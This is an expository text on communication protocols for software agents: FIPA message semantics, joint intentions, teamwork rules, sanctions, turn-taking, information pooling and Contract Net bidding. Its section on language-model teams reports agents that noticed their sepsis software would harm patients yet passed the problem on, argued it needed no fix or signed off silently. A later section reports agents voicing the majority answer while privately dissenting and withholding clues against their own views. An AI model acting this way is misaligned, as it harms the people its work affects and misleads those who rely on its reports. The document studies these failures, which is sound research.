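FIPA's Request protocol imposes a duty to reply. When Bob asks Sally to deliver figs, she must refuse or agree, and if she agrees she must later report the outcome. FIPA lets her skip the agreement if, for example, the job is so quick that she will finish before Bob's deadline for a reply. Either agent may answer that it did not understand a message, which can end the exchange and void any commitments made during it. If Bob cancels, Sally must report whether the cancellation succeeded.

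The duty to reply comes from the protocol, not from the request. FIPA's separate library of message types (2002) gives the example of Harry, who asks a friend whether it is raining. He can assume that she knows what he wants, but not that she will answer, because she is independent and may be busy. Sally has to answer Bob only because they are both following the Request protocol.

Even then, the duty is incomplete. The protocol mentions a reply time but sets no consequence for missing it, and FIPA explicitly leaves out unexpected endings and the effects of asynchrony. If Sally never replies, Bob can't tell from the standard when she is in breach or what he may do about it.

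### What FIPA means by "inform"

FIPA defines each message type by the sender's state of mind. Suppose Sally (i) informs Bob (j) that the figs have shipped (φ):

```
precondition:     Bᵢ φ  ∧  ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ)
intended effect:  Bⱼ φ
```

Bᵢ φ means that Sally believes φ. Bifⱼ φ means that Bob already believes φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼ φ means that he is unsure but leans one way. So Sally must believe that the figs have shipped, and she must not already believe that Bob has a view on this. She doesn't have to find out what he thinks. If she believes that he leans towards the truth, she should send "confirm" instead, and if she believes that he is wrong, "disconfirm". The second half of the precondition keeps the three message types from overlapping.

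The message is intended to make Bob believe the figs have shipped, but FIPA doesn't guarantee that he will. Bob may conclude from it that Sally believes the statement and wants him to believe it too. Whether he believes it depends on how far he trusts her.

Suppose Sally sends this message knowing that the figs are still in her warehouse. The message has the right form and comes at the right point in the protocol. It breaks FIPA's rule only because she doesn't believe it, and nobody outside her agent can see that. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) objected to definitions of this kind because there is no uniform way to determine what independent agents of different designs believe or intend.

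FIPA concedes that it has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the definitions. It also allows an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the assumptions of a simple Java program, so even someone with all of Sally's code might not be able to tell what her agent believes.

The precondition also rules out harmless messages. If Bob and Sally have agreed on $10, she can't close by sending "so that's $10" as an "inform", because she knows he already knows.

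The definition of "agree" is more troubling for a buyer. FIPA treats agreeing as informing someone of an intention. When Sally agrees to deliver the figs, she reports that she intends to, and if she changes her mind the next day, her report was still true when she sent it. Singh instead defines messages by the public commitments they create. An "inform" then makes Sally answerable for the truth of her statement, and Bob can check it against the haulier's records without asking what she believed.

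An agent can use FIPA's definitions internally to choose a message by its intended effect, but they work much less well as rules between agents that don't know each other.

### What teammates owe each other

Relying on agents' beliefs causes less trouble when one designer builds every member of a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, derived a duty to notify from what it means to pursue a goal together. Their example is a convoy in which driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out in *Teamwork* that ordinary traffic is also coordinated, but is not teamwork.

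Suppose each driver merely intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to continue and can speed away. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on without him. The arrangement can fail even if both drivers are considerate, because B may be afraid to pull over in case A misunderstands why he stopped.

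Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint persistent goal. Two agents have one for a goal p, which they hold for a reason q, if:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p has come true, that it never will, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

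Mutual belief means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately found that p is true or impossible and is trying to make that mutually believed. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* uses a version that also covers an agent that privately finds that the goal has become irrelevant.

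The duty to notify follows from the third condition. Suppose Bob and his sister have agreed to get a kilo of figs for a party and are trying different shops. She might buy the figs, learn that there are none in town, or hear that the host has called off the party. In each case she can stop shopping, but she has to tell Bob and keep trying to reach him until they both know. Until he hears from her, Bob can assume that she is still looking or is about to tell him why she has stopped.

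Levesque and colleagues conclude that a party to a contract must do what it agreed to do and also be prepared to show the other party that it has done so. They suggest that this is why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables.

The theory assumes that teammates can always reach mutual belief eventually. Strictly, they can't if the network may lose messages. If Bob's sister texts him and he confirms, he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, and if she acknowledges it, she doesn't know whether her acknowledgement did. Levesque and colleagues note that the reason q can include an expiry date. If Bob and his sister both know that the plan lapses at six o'clock, neither has to send a message to end it then.

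The theory also has the same problem as FIPA's "inform". The duty begins with a private belief, so others can't check whether an agent has met it. If Sally's agent withheld the news that the figs had spoiled, Bob couldn't show when it had found out. The rule therefore works best as a specification for designing one's own agents, which is how Tambe uses it.

### Conventions, and the price of a message

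Nicholas Jennings used the term "conventions" for rules that specify when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must then do, including what it must tell its partners. The joint-intention theory amounts to one such convention, and a designer could choose a looser one.

Jennings's own model, joint responsibility, adds a commitment to a common plan. Teammates who share only a goal may pursue it in ways that cancel each other out. The commitments to the goal and to the plan need separate rules, because an agent should act differently when it drops the plan than when it drops the goal. If the market where Bob's sister was going to buy figs has closed, the plan has failed, but the party still needs figs, so she and Bob have to agree on another plan. Jennings implemented the model in GRATE*, a system for managing electricity transportation.

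Tambe tested joint intentions on a larger scale, with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. His first version gave the pilots a hand-written coordination plan for each situation, and the plans kept failing. In one run, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home without telling the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

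He replaced the special plans with STEAM, a general set of 283 rules for teamwork. Before a team starts a joint task, the leader proposes it and every member confirms. If the confirmations don't come within a time limit, the leader repeats the proposal. Each pilot keeps its own record of what the team mutually believes. A pilot that finds that a task is finished, impossible or irrelevant can end it only by updating that record, which usually means telling the others.

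Telling the others every time would swamp the team, so STEAM weighs the cost of a message against the cost of silence. Let B be the benefit of ending the task, Cc the cost of the message, τ the probability that the others don't already know, and Cmt the penalty for miscoordination if they don't:

- A message gives an expected value of B − Cc.
- Silence gives an expected value of B − τ·Cmt.

The pilot should therefore send the message when τ·Cmt > Cc. If a message costs 1, a mix-up costs 20 and there is a one-in-ten chance that the others don't know, silence has an expected cost of 2, so the pilot should send the message. In clear weather, pilots don't report that they have reached a waypoint, because everyone can see it and a mistake would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks, because although their teammates have probably seen them too, the harm would be great if they hadn't.

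A pilot may also be unsure whether an event ends the task. If δ is the probability that it does and Cn is the nuisance of a false alarm, the pilot should announce the end of the task when δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn. When δ is low, the pilot can instead send a message that only warns of a threat.

Tambe compared this "balanced" team with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that did so only when the penalty for silence was high. He ran teams of four through six versions of an attack mission, with changes to visibility, radio access and the cost of messages:

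- The balanced team completed all six and sent more or fewer messages as conditions changed.
- The cautious team also completed all six, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, its simulation could no longer run in real time.
- The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions, because nobody sent a message that the others needed.

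In a second domain, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team got through one scenario with only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports arrive late, the reckless team failed but the balanced team still coped. Too little communication may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

STEAM uses only rough values (low, medium and high) and relies on the programmers to supply the costs. The rule also doesn't cover a pilot that can no longer send anything. To handle that case, STEAM specifies how each member's role contributes to the task, so if the others see that the only scout has crashed, they can conclude that the task has failed. They then look for a substitute, and if there isn't one, they go home together.

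### Deadlines and sanctions

Bob can't see whether Sally has crashed. As with a commitment, he can show that she is in breach only if her reply had a deadline, because otherwise she could still reply later.

The designer also has to choose which event the deadline applies to. If Sally must *send* her reply by noon, the rule is fair to her, but Bob can't tell a late reply from one that the network delayed or lost. If Bob must *receive* it by noon, he can see the breach himself, but Sally bears the risk of a slow network. When a time limit is missed, STEAM's leader sensibly repeats the message before drawing any conclusion.

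A deadline alone doesn't let Bob tell whether Sally's agent has breached a duty to notify. Under a rule like "tell Bob within an hour of learning that the figs have spoiled", the hour starts at a moment that only Sally's agent can know. The designer can instead count the time from an event that both sides see, or require reports at fixed times, such as a report on the condition of the figs every day by five. If no report arrives by five, Sally's agent has breached the duty, whatever it knew. It can still send a false report, but Bob can later compare that message with the figs.

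In a norm-governed system, the designer writes such duties down explicitly and expects that agents will sometimes break them. Each norm then needs a consequence for breaking it. Here is one that a marketplace might adopt for Purchase:

| Part of the norm | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Seller |
| What triggers the duty | The marketplace delivers a buyer's request |
| What the seller must do | Send an offer or a refusal |
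| Deadline | One hour after delivery |
| Sanction | $1 from the seller's deposit, and no new requests for a day after three breaches |

An electronic institution is a marketplace or similar setting where software enforces rules like these. The agents send their messages through the institution, so it can keep one record with one clock. Bob and Sally then can't disagree about whether her offer came in time, but both have to trust whoever runs the institution.

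Sanctions work best when they don't need the offender's cooperation, since Sally could ignore a fine as easily as a promised refund. The institution can collect a deposit in advance, lower her public rating or stop passing her requests. The sanction also needs to be large enough, because losing $1 won't deter a seller who saves $5 by ignoring a request.

### When nobody in a team speaks up

Sanctions are meant for agents with conflicting interests, but silence can also be a problem among agents that work for the same owner. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language-model agents that shared a goal. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the work into eight parts, and each coder wrote one.

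One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No solution could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models and ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

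The teams usually sacrificed more patients than a single agent running the same model. The share of sepsis cases their software caught was lower by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For the two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from a team's results on another task.

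To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. An agent that noticed the harm might instead pass the problem to someone else, argue that it didn't need fixing, or say nothing and sign off. The researchers could check what each agent privately knew because they had every transcript, but Bob can never check this in Sally's agent.

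Teams tested less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders don't help in emergencies. They then estimated how much of each set-up's advantage over the ordinary team came from these three behaviours:

| Set-up in the sepsis task | Gain in cases caught over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
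|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a written specification that the manager shared with every coder. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the system or noticed harm, but it seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious.

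The gains are causal effects of the set-ups, which the researchers assigned at random. The breakdown of the gains is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign testing or fixing. Whether an agent tried to fix the software is also so closely related to the final score that it was bound to explain much of it.

The rule closest to a duty to notify required coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. It didn't close the gap in the sepsis task, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A duty to report has no effect until someone notices a problem, which happened in only about 27% of the ordinary teams' sepsis runs. The reporting and responsibility rules both also told coders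 to test the whole system, so naming one agent and giving it the power to act probably mattered more than the instruction to test.

The safety lead helped less in the recommender task, where it raised the safety score by an average of only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Agents noticed harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs of this task, and the three behaviours explained little of the gap. The lead and the document together raised the score by 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent.

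Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead, who stood outside the chain of delegation and had authority over the whole team, raised the score above the single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps on this task. All five models were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

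## Who speaks and what gets shared in a group

An agent may never send a fact that the others need, because nobody asks for it or because the agent never gets a turn. Protocols for sharing information therefore have rules about who can ask, who speaks next and sometimes what a turn must contain.

### Asking and being told

In FIPA's Query protocol, Bob asks Sally whether something is true ("Are the figs in stock?") or asks for the value that fits a description ("What is the price of figs?"). The exchange ends when she refuses, reports a failure or answers. In FIPA's Subscribe protocol, Bob asks once for a value, such as the price of figs, and for every later change to it. If Sally agrees, she sends him the current price, then the new price each time it changes, until he cancels or she reports a failure.

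If Bob asks for the price every hour and it changes once a week, he learns nothing new from nearly all of his 168 weekly queries, and his figure can still be almost an hour out of date. With a subscription, Sally sends him one message a week, but she has to keep a list of subscribers and message each of them at every change.

Silence is ambiguous here too, since Bob can't tell an unchanged price from a lost update. Reports at fixed times would remove this ambiguity but add back some of the saved communication.

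Both protocols depend on Bob knowing what to ask about. If Sally packs her figs alongside nuts and Bob has a nut allergy, he will never learn about the nuts by subscribing to the price.

### A proof that neither agent could build alone

Inquiry dialogues deal with part of this problem, because one agent's question can show the other which of its own facts matter. In *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009), two agents take strict turns. On each turn, an agent can open a question, assert an argument, or close, which signals that it has nothing to add. Each agent has private beliefs, which are facts and rules ranked by reliability, with 1 the most reliable. The beliefs an agent uses in an argument go into its public commitment store, where the other agent can use them too.

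In their example, a breast surgeon's agent and a patient's agent work out whether the patient should have a mammogram. (The medical rules are only illustrative.) They start with these beliefs:

| Patient's agent | Surgeon's agent |
|---|---|
| The patient has breast pain (1) | Pain that is non-cyclical is a reason for a mammogram (3) |
| The pain is non-cyclical (1) | Pregnancy is a reason against a mammogram (1) |
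| The patient is pregnant (2) | |

Neither agent can build an argument alone, because one has only facts and the other only rules. The dialogue takes 17 moves:

| Move | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon's | Opens the question of a mammogram |
| 2 | Patient's | Closes |
| 3 | Surgeon's | Opens a sub-dialogue on the rule about pain |
| 4 | Patient's | Asserts that the patient has pain |
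| 5 | Surgeon's | Closes |
| 6 | Patient's | Asserts that the pain is non-cyclical |
| 7 | Surgeon's | Asserts the argument for a mammogram |
| 8–9 | Both | Close the sub-dialogue |
| 10 | Patient's | Closes the main question |
| 11 | Surgeon's | Opens a sub-dialogue on the rule about pregnancy |
| 12 | Patient's | Asserts that the patient is pregnant |
| 13 | Surgeon's | Asserts the argument against a mammogram |
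| 14–17 | Both | Close the sub-dialogue, then the main question |

An argument is only as reliable as its weakest belief. The argument for a mammogram has level 3 and the argument against it has level 2. A lower level means a more reliable argument, so the argument against it wins.

The patient's agent knew about the pregnancy from the start but had no reason to mention it, and at move 10 it was ready to stop. The pregnancy came out because opening a rule puts its conditions on a public list, called the query store, and both agents then try to supply them. Black and Hunter's protocol also requires both agents to close in succession before a dialogue ends. Without this requirement, the surgeon's agent would have ended the sub-dialogue at move 5, before it learned that the pain was non-cyclical.

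Black and Hunter give the agents a strategy as well as a protocol. An agent asserts a relevant argument if it can build one. If it can't, it opens a relevant rule it knows, and it closes only if it can do neither. They prove that two agents following this strategy reach the same result as one agent with all their beliefs. By their account, agents using an earlier protocol by Leila Amgoud and colleagues could finish without finding an argument that their combined beliefs supported.

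Black and Hunter avoid pooling all the beliefs at the start, though it would be simpler, because they want to protect medical privacy and avoid sending huge belief bases. Their guarantee covers only cooperative agents that don't lie, and it gives a medical student's beliefs the same standing as a consultant's.

Black and Hunter expect their system to extend easily to larger groups, with agents speaking in a fixed order and sending every message to everyone. *Tractable inquiry in information-rich environments* describes an implementation for more than two agents. With an exhaustive strategy, turn order should matter little, because every agent keeps contributing until it has nothing relevant left to add. Turn order matters more when time is short or agents can choose to stay quiet.

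### Who gets the floor

People in conversation manage without a list of speakers. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, described the rules that people seem to follow at each point where the current speaker could be finished:

1. If the speaker has selected someone, for example by asking that person a question, the selected person has the right and the duty to speak next. Nobody else does.
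2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may continue but doesn't have to.
4. If the speaker continues, the same rules apply at the next possible end.

Only a person the current speaker selects has to speak. Everyone else is at most allowed to, so if nobody asks about a fact, the group hears it only if someone who knows it chooses to speak and starts soon enough.

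Designers of agent groups can use this scheme or replace it. The main options differ in who decides, and therefore in what can go unsaid:

| Method | Who speaks next | What can go unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | The next agent on a list | Little for want of a turn, but an urgent point has to wait |
| Moderator | Whichever agent the moderator picks | Facts held by an agent that the moderator overlooks |
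| Bidding | The agent that bids highest | Facts whose holder doesn't realize that they matter |
| Free entry, with silence allowed | Whichever agent sends first, if any does | The same facts, and those of agents that are slow or reluctant |

A fixed speaking order requires no state beyond a list of agents and the current position in it, which every agent can read. If agents can instead speak whenever they choose, each decides by its own judgement, which the others never see.

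### Training a model to stay silent

Language models normally reply to whatever they receive, so in a group they tend to speak too often. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for training models to choose between speaking and staying silent. OpenAI models wrote 16,000 conversations between an AI assistant and two to six people, based on questions from Yahoo Answers. The researchers split these into 216,799 examples, each containing recent messages and the choice the assistant should make. The assistant should speak in about one example in seven, and in 86% of those cases nobody has addressed it by name.

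The table converts the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, into results for 1,000 turns, of which 137 call for the assistant to speak:

| Version of the model | Speaks when it should | Speaks when it shouldn't | Stays silent when it should speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 119 | 631 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned on the examples | 66 | 38 | 71 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 112 | 196 | 25 |

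Fine-tuning stopped most of the interruptions but made the model miss half of its cues. A version with 70 billion parameters did little better, missing 49%. Reinforcement learning with rewards that treated the two errors differently recovered most of the missed cues, but mistaken interruptions then outnumbered useful contributions. Training can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other, and the designer still has to decide how many interruptions to accept for each useful remark.

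The model that wrote the conversations in When2Speak also supplied the correct choices, so the scores measure agreement with that model's habits. *Speak or Stay Silent*, a 2026 dataset by Bhagtani and colleagues, instead takes about 120,000 examples from recorded meetings, the TV series *Friends* and earnings calls. DiscussLLM, by Patel and colleagues in 2025, uses generated conversations in which a model steps in for specific reasons, such as correcting a fact or defining a term.

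An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by basing its decision to speak on something checkable. The speech agent in *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) reads a document before a meeting and speaks only if the group misses or misstates something that the document settles. It first waits a few turns to let people correct themselves.

Oh and colleagues tested the agent on generated discussions of 180 research papers, after planting gaps and errors in the discussions. When the group corrected its own error or answered its own question, the agent stayed silent in 97% of cases. When the group didn't, the agent spoke up for 91% of the missing facts and 77% of the errors. Many of the errors it missed involved facts from other documents, which it couldn't check.

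In live meetings with 23 people, an agent made 164 contributions, of which 163 were at least partly correct. Participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for someone to give it the floor, which let the group decide when it spoke.

### Timing in Mafia and Werewolf

Mafia and Werewolf are versions of a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone votes on whom to remove. Speaking too much or too little can look suspicious, so timing is part of the strategy.

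In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put one language-model agent into each of 21 Mafia games with people, who typed whenever they liked. The agent repeatedly uses one prompt to decide whether to send a message now, and another to write the message. The first prompt encourages it to speak if it has sent less than an equal share of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. The agent also waits one second per word to imitate typing.

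The agent's timing closely matched that of the human players. It sent 4.3 messages per daytime discussion, compared with 4.5 for a person, and won about as often. Its messages were a clearer sign that it was an agent than its timing was, since they averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for a person. After the games, 59.6% of the players correctly identified the agent, whereas a player guessing at random among about seven others would have been right only 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nonetheless read the result as a sign that people struggled to detect it.

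The most talkative players were the most likely to lose a vote. This doesn't show that talking caused the votes, because a player under suspicion has more reason to talk.

In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), by Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, agents bid for each turn on a scale from 0, if they would rather listen, to 4, if someone has just addressed them. The highest bidder speaks. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues point out in *Beyond What to Say* (2026) that with both this bidding and the Mafia agent's schedule, the decision to speak does not depend on what the agent would say.

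Their own Werewolf agent, adapted from a framework called Inner Thoughts, reverses the order. When someone speaks or the chat goes quiet, the agent drafts several private thoughts, and a model scores how worthwhile each would be to express, from 1 to 5. Relevance, timing, usefulness to its team and the risk of exposing its role all count. The agent then applies a different threshold in each situation:

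- If someone has addressed the agent, it always speaks.
- If the floor is open, it speaks if its best thought scores at least 4.0.
- If someone else is due to reply, it cuts in only if its best thought scores at least 4.3.

A quick reaction can also get through occasionally, so that the agents don't all fall silent. These rules are close to the 1974 conversational rules, except that an agent with a strong enough reason can take a turn that belongs to someone else.

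Tanaka and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that stayed silent when someone else was due to reply and spoke 30% of the time when anyone could speak. Ten people watched 60 recorded games between agents, half with each type of agent. They rated the new agent higher on all six measures of dialogue quality, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four of them said the simpler agent's games felt more human, three chose the new agent's, and three called it a tie.

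The new agent often failed to answer direct questions, probably because it makes five model calls before it speaks, while the simpler agent makes two. An agent that must reply would do better to skip the deliberation.

### Assigned turns and willing speakers

None of these games compares a fixed speaking order with letting agents decide when to speak. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) does, in simulated town-hall meetings about a requirement to install solar panels, with agents that support it, oppose it or are undecided. At every step, each agent privately reports how much the discussion conflicts with its opinion, how risky it would be to speak, and whether it wants to. In the rotation condition, agents speak in a set order, while in the willing condition, the next speaker is the agent that wants to speak and reports the shortest thinking time.

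They combined the private reports into two indices that run from 0 to 1, one for tension with the others' views and one for social pressure to keep quiet. The table shows how the odds that an agent wants to speak change when an index rises by 0.1:

| Index that rises by 0.1 | With a fixed order | With willing speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Tension with the others' views | 4.3 times the odds | 2.1 times the odds |
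| Social pressure to keep quiet | 0.24 times the odds | 0.48 times the odds |

Disagreement made agents more likely to join the discussion, and feeling outnumbered made them less likely to. Both effects were weaker with willing speakers, but those agents also reported more pressure and were less inclined to speak at average levels of both indices. An agent that wanted to speak had 3.3 times the odds of getting a turn that it would have had in a fixed speaking order.

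Free entry thus served agents that were keen to speak well and did less for those that felt they were in a minority. When nobody volunteered, one option in the experiment was to make a randomly chosen agent speak. This keeps the discussion going, but the chosen agent may not be the one with the most to add. The link between the indices and willingness may be partly an artefact, because a model that has just reported high pressure is likely to give a consistent answer to the next question. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure whether useful information went unsaid.

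### Facts that nobody mentions

Hidden-profile tests, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised in 1985, measure how well a group pools its information. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by sharing the facts that each of them alone holds. Nobody is told which facts the others have.

HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language-model agents, comes from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents must choose between West City, which lies across a bridge, East Town, which lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact of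 its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No single fact is alarming enough to change the mind of the agent that holds it.

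Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. People have the same trouble. On three of the tasks, 12.5% of human participants chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% of those who had all the facts.

The cause could be that agents don't share their facts or that they can't combine them. Li and colleagues separated the two by changing the discussion rules on 18 tasks:

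| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share facts and objections for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the opening round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could nearly always combine the facts once they were public, but the agents agreed on the popular answer before anyone had mentioned the facts against it. In the mammogram example, the surgeon's agent had a rule that gave it a reason to ask about pregnancy, but nothing in a hidden-profile task prompts an agent to ask about the dam.

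More turns didn't solve this. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 10.8% of the time after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) similarly reports that models often failed to benefit from extra turns in MT-PingEval, a set of games with private information. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes.

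The effect of adding an agent instructed to dissent depends on the model. Adding one raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### Agents that go along with the majority

An agent can also take its turn and misreport its answer. To detect this, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once in public and once in a private query that no other agent would see. They then modelled how a correct minority grows or shrinks, using three quantities:

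- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does so also switches to that answer in private.
- *γ* is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting those it moves away.

If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

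Λ = 1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The minority grows if Λ is above 1, which happens when *c*, the rate at which agents hide their dissent, is below a critical value, c* = γ/(γ + a). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, c* is about 0.55. The right answer then spreads if agents hide their dissent 40% of the time (Λ = 1.16) and dies out if they hide it 70% of the time (Λ = 0.83).

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on hidden-profile tasks. The further a team's *c* was above its critical value, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered *c*, and telling them to value cohesion raised it. Making agents always go along with the majority nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Making them always state their own answer instead helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

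Models that reason at length before answering often voiced dissent but readily adopted the majority's answer. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues against it. The group therefore needs the evidence against each agent's answer as well as an honest vote in every turn. Switching off the reasoning made discussion more useful.

### Whether a better turn rule helps

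*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed speaking order with a moderator. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The moderator then challenges the leading answer, asks about a disagreement, asks for a new fact, or invites an agent that has said little to share what it knows. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose view is furthest from the group's, and requests for facts go to the agent that has sent the fewest messages.

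On HiddenBench, the best version averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% for a fixed speaking order and about 70% for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. Newer models also do better with the moderator. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 95% with all the facts but only 43% after discussion in a fixed order, and the moderator raised the 43% to 100%. The gain was smaller on a set of travel-planning tasks, from 50% to 67%.

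The comparison changes more than the speaking order, because the moderator also asks for particular kinds of content and can test alternative requests on copies of the conversation before choosing the one that works best. When Babu and colleagues removed one request at a time, accuracy fell most without the invitation to quiet agents, which suggests that getting them to speak matters.

The test of speaker choice alone measured only the improvement after a single message, not the final answers. The routing rule produced the largest average improvement, while a fixed order came slightly closer to the best available speaker on another measure. So there is good evidence that requests for unshared facts help a group, but much weaker evidence that choosing a better speaker would help without them.

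In Li and colleagues' experiment, teams were even more accurate when every agent had to state all its facts. This rule suits only a team that works for one owner and has few facts to share. When buying from Sally, for example, Bob would be unwise to start by telling her the most he is willing to pay.

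## Allocating tasks and bargaining

Bidding and bargaining protocols let agents with different interests keep their costs and limits private. The protocols control which offers agents may make, when they may make them, and which offer wins.

### Contract Net

In Contract Net, agents bid for a task. The agent that has the task is the manager, and the agents that might do it are contractors. These roles last for only one task, so a contractor can split its job into parts and become the manager of each.

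Suppose Sally has sold Bob a crate of figs and needs someone to deliver it. Under FIPA's version of the protocol, she and three hauliers, Lena, Omar and Tess, go through four steps:

1. Sally sends each haulier a call that describes the job and sets a deadline for replies, say noon.
2. Each haulier must send a bid or a refusal. Lena asks for $6, Omar for $9 and Tess for $11.
3. After noon, Sally accepts Lena's bid and rejects the other two.
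4. Lena delivers the crate and reports that she has done so, or reports that she has failed.

This takes ten messages. The bids are binding, so Sally's acceptance commits Lena to the job. Because of the deadline, Sally doesn't have to wait forever for a haulier that never replies, and she automatically rejects any late bid. In FIPA's iterated version, she can also send a revised call to some of the bidders to get better bids, as many times as she likes.

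Smith designed the original protocol for cooperating computers and tried to keep the number of messages low. A contractor bids only when it is idle. The manager can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, and it does not notify the losing bidders. If the manager gets no bids, it can ask for immediate replies, and each contractor then answers that it is busy, is ineligible, or ranks other tasks higher. If they are all busy, the manager can wait and try again, but if they are all ineligible, it has to relax its requirements.

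Sally alone holds the ranked list of bids. Omar learns that he lost, but he can't check whether she chose the best bid.

Smith left open how a contractor should set its price. Sandholm (1993) based the price on marginal cost, the amount a job adds to the cost of the contractor's existing work. If Lena's van is going to Bob's street anyway, the crate might cost her only $4 extra, while it costs Omar $7 and Tess $9. Each of them adds $2 of profit.

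Bids are harder to judge when the contractors are language-model agents. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that these agents' skills are hard to quantify and their results are uncertain. *Agora* (2026) builds each bid from the agent's price, its speed and its calibrated confidence, an estimate of its chance of success. It raises the confidence to a power between 0 and 1, so that small differences near certainty matter less. With a power of 0.5, a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the score by 0.02, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers it by 0.07. The auction needs one extra model query for each eligible agent on each task, so 20 tasks and five agents could require 100 queries before any work begins.

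### Bidding on several tasks at once

Suppose Lena has one van, and three sellers send her calls for bids on the same morning. If she bids on all three jobs, she may win more than she can do, but if she bids on only one and keeps the van free for it, she may lose that job and have no work. Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) named this the *eager bidder problem*.

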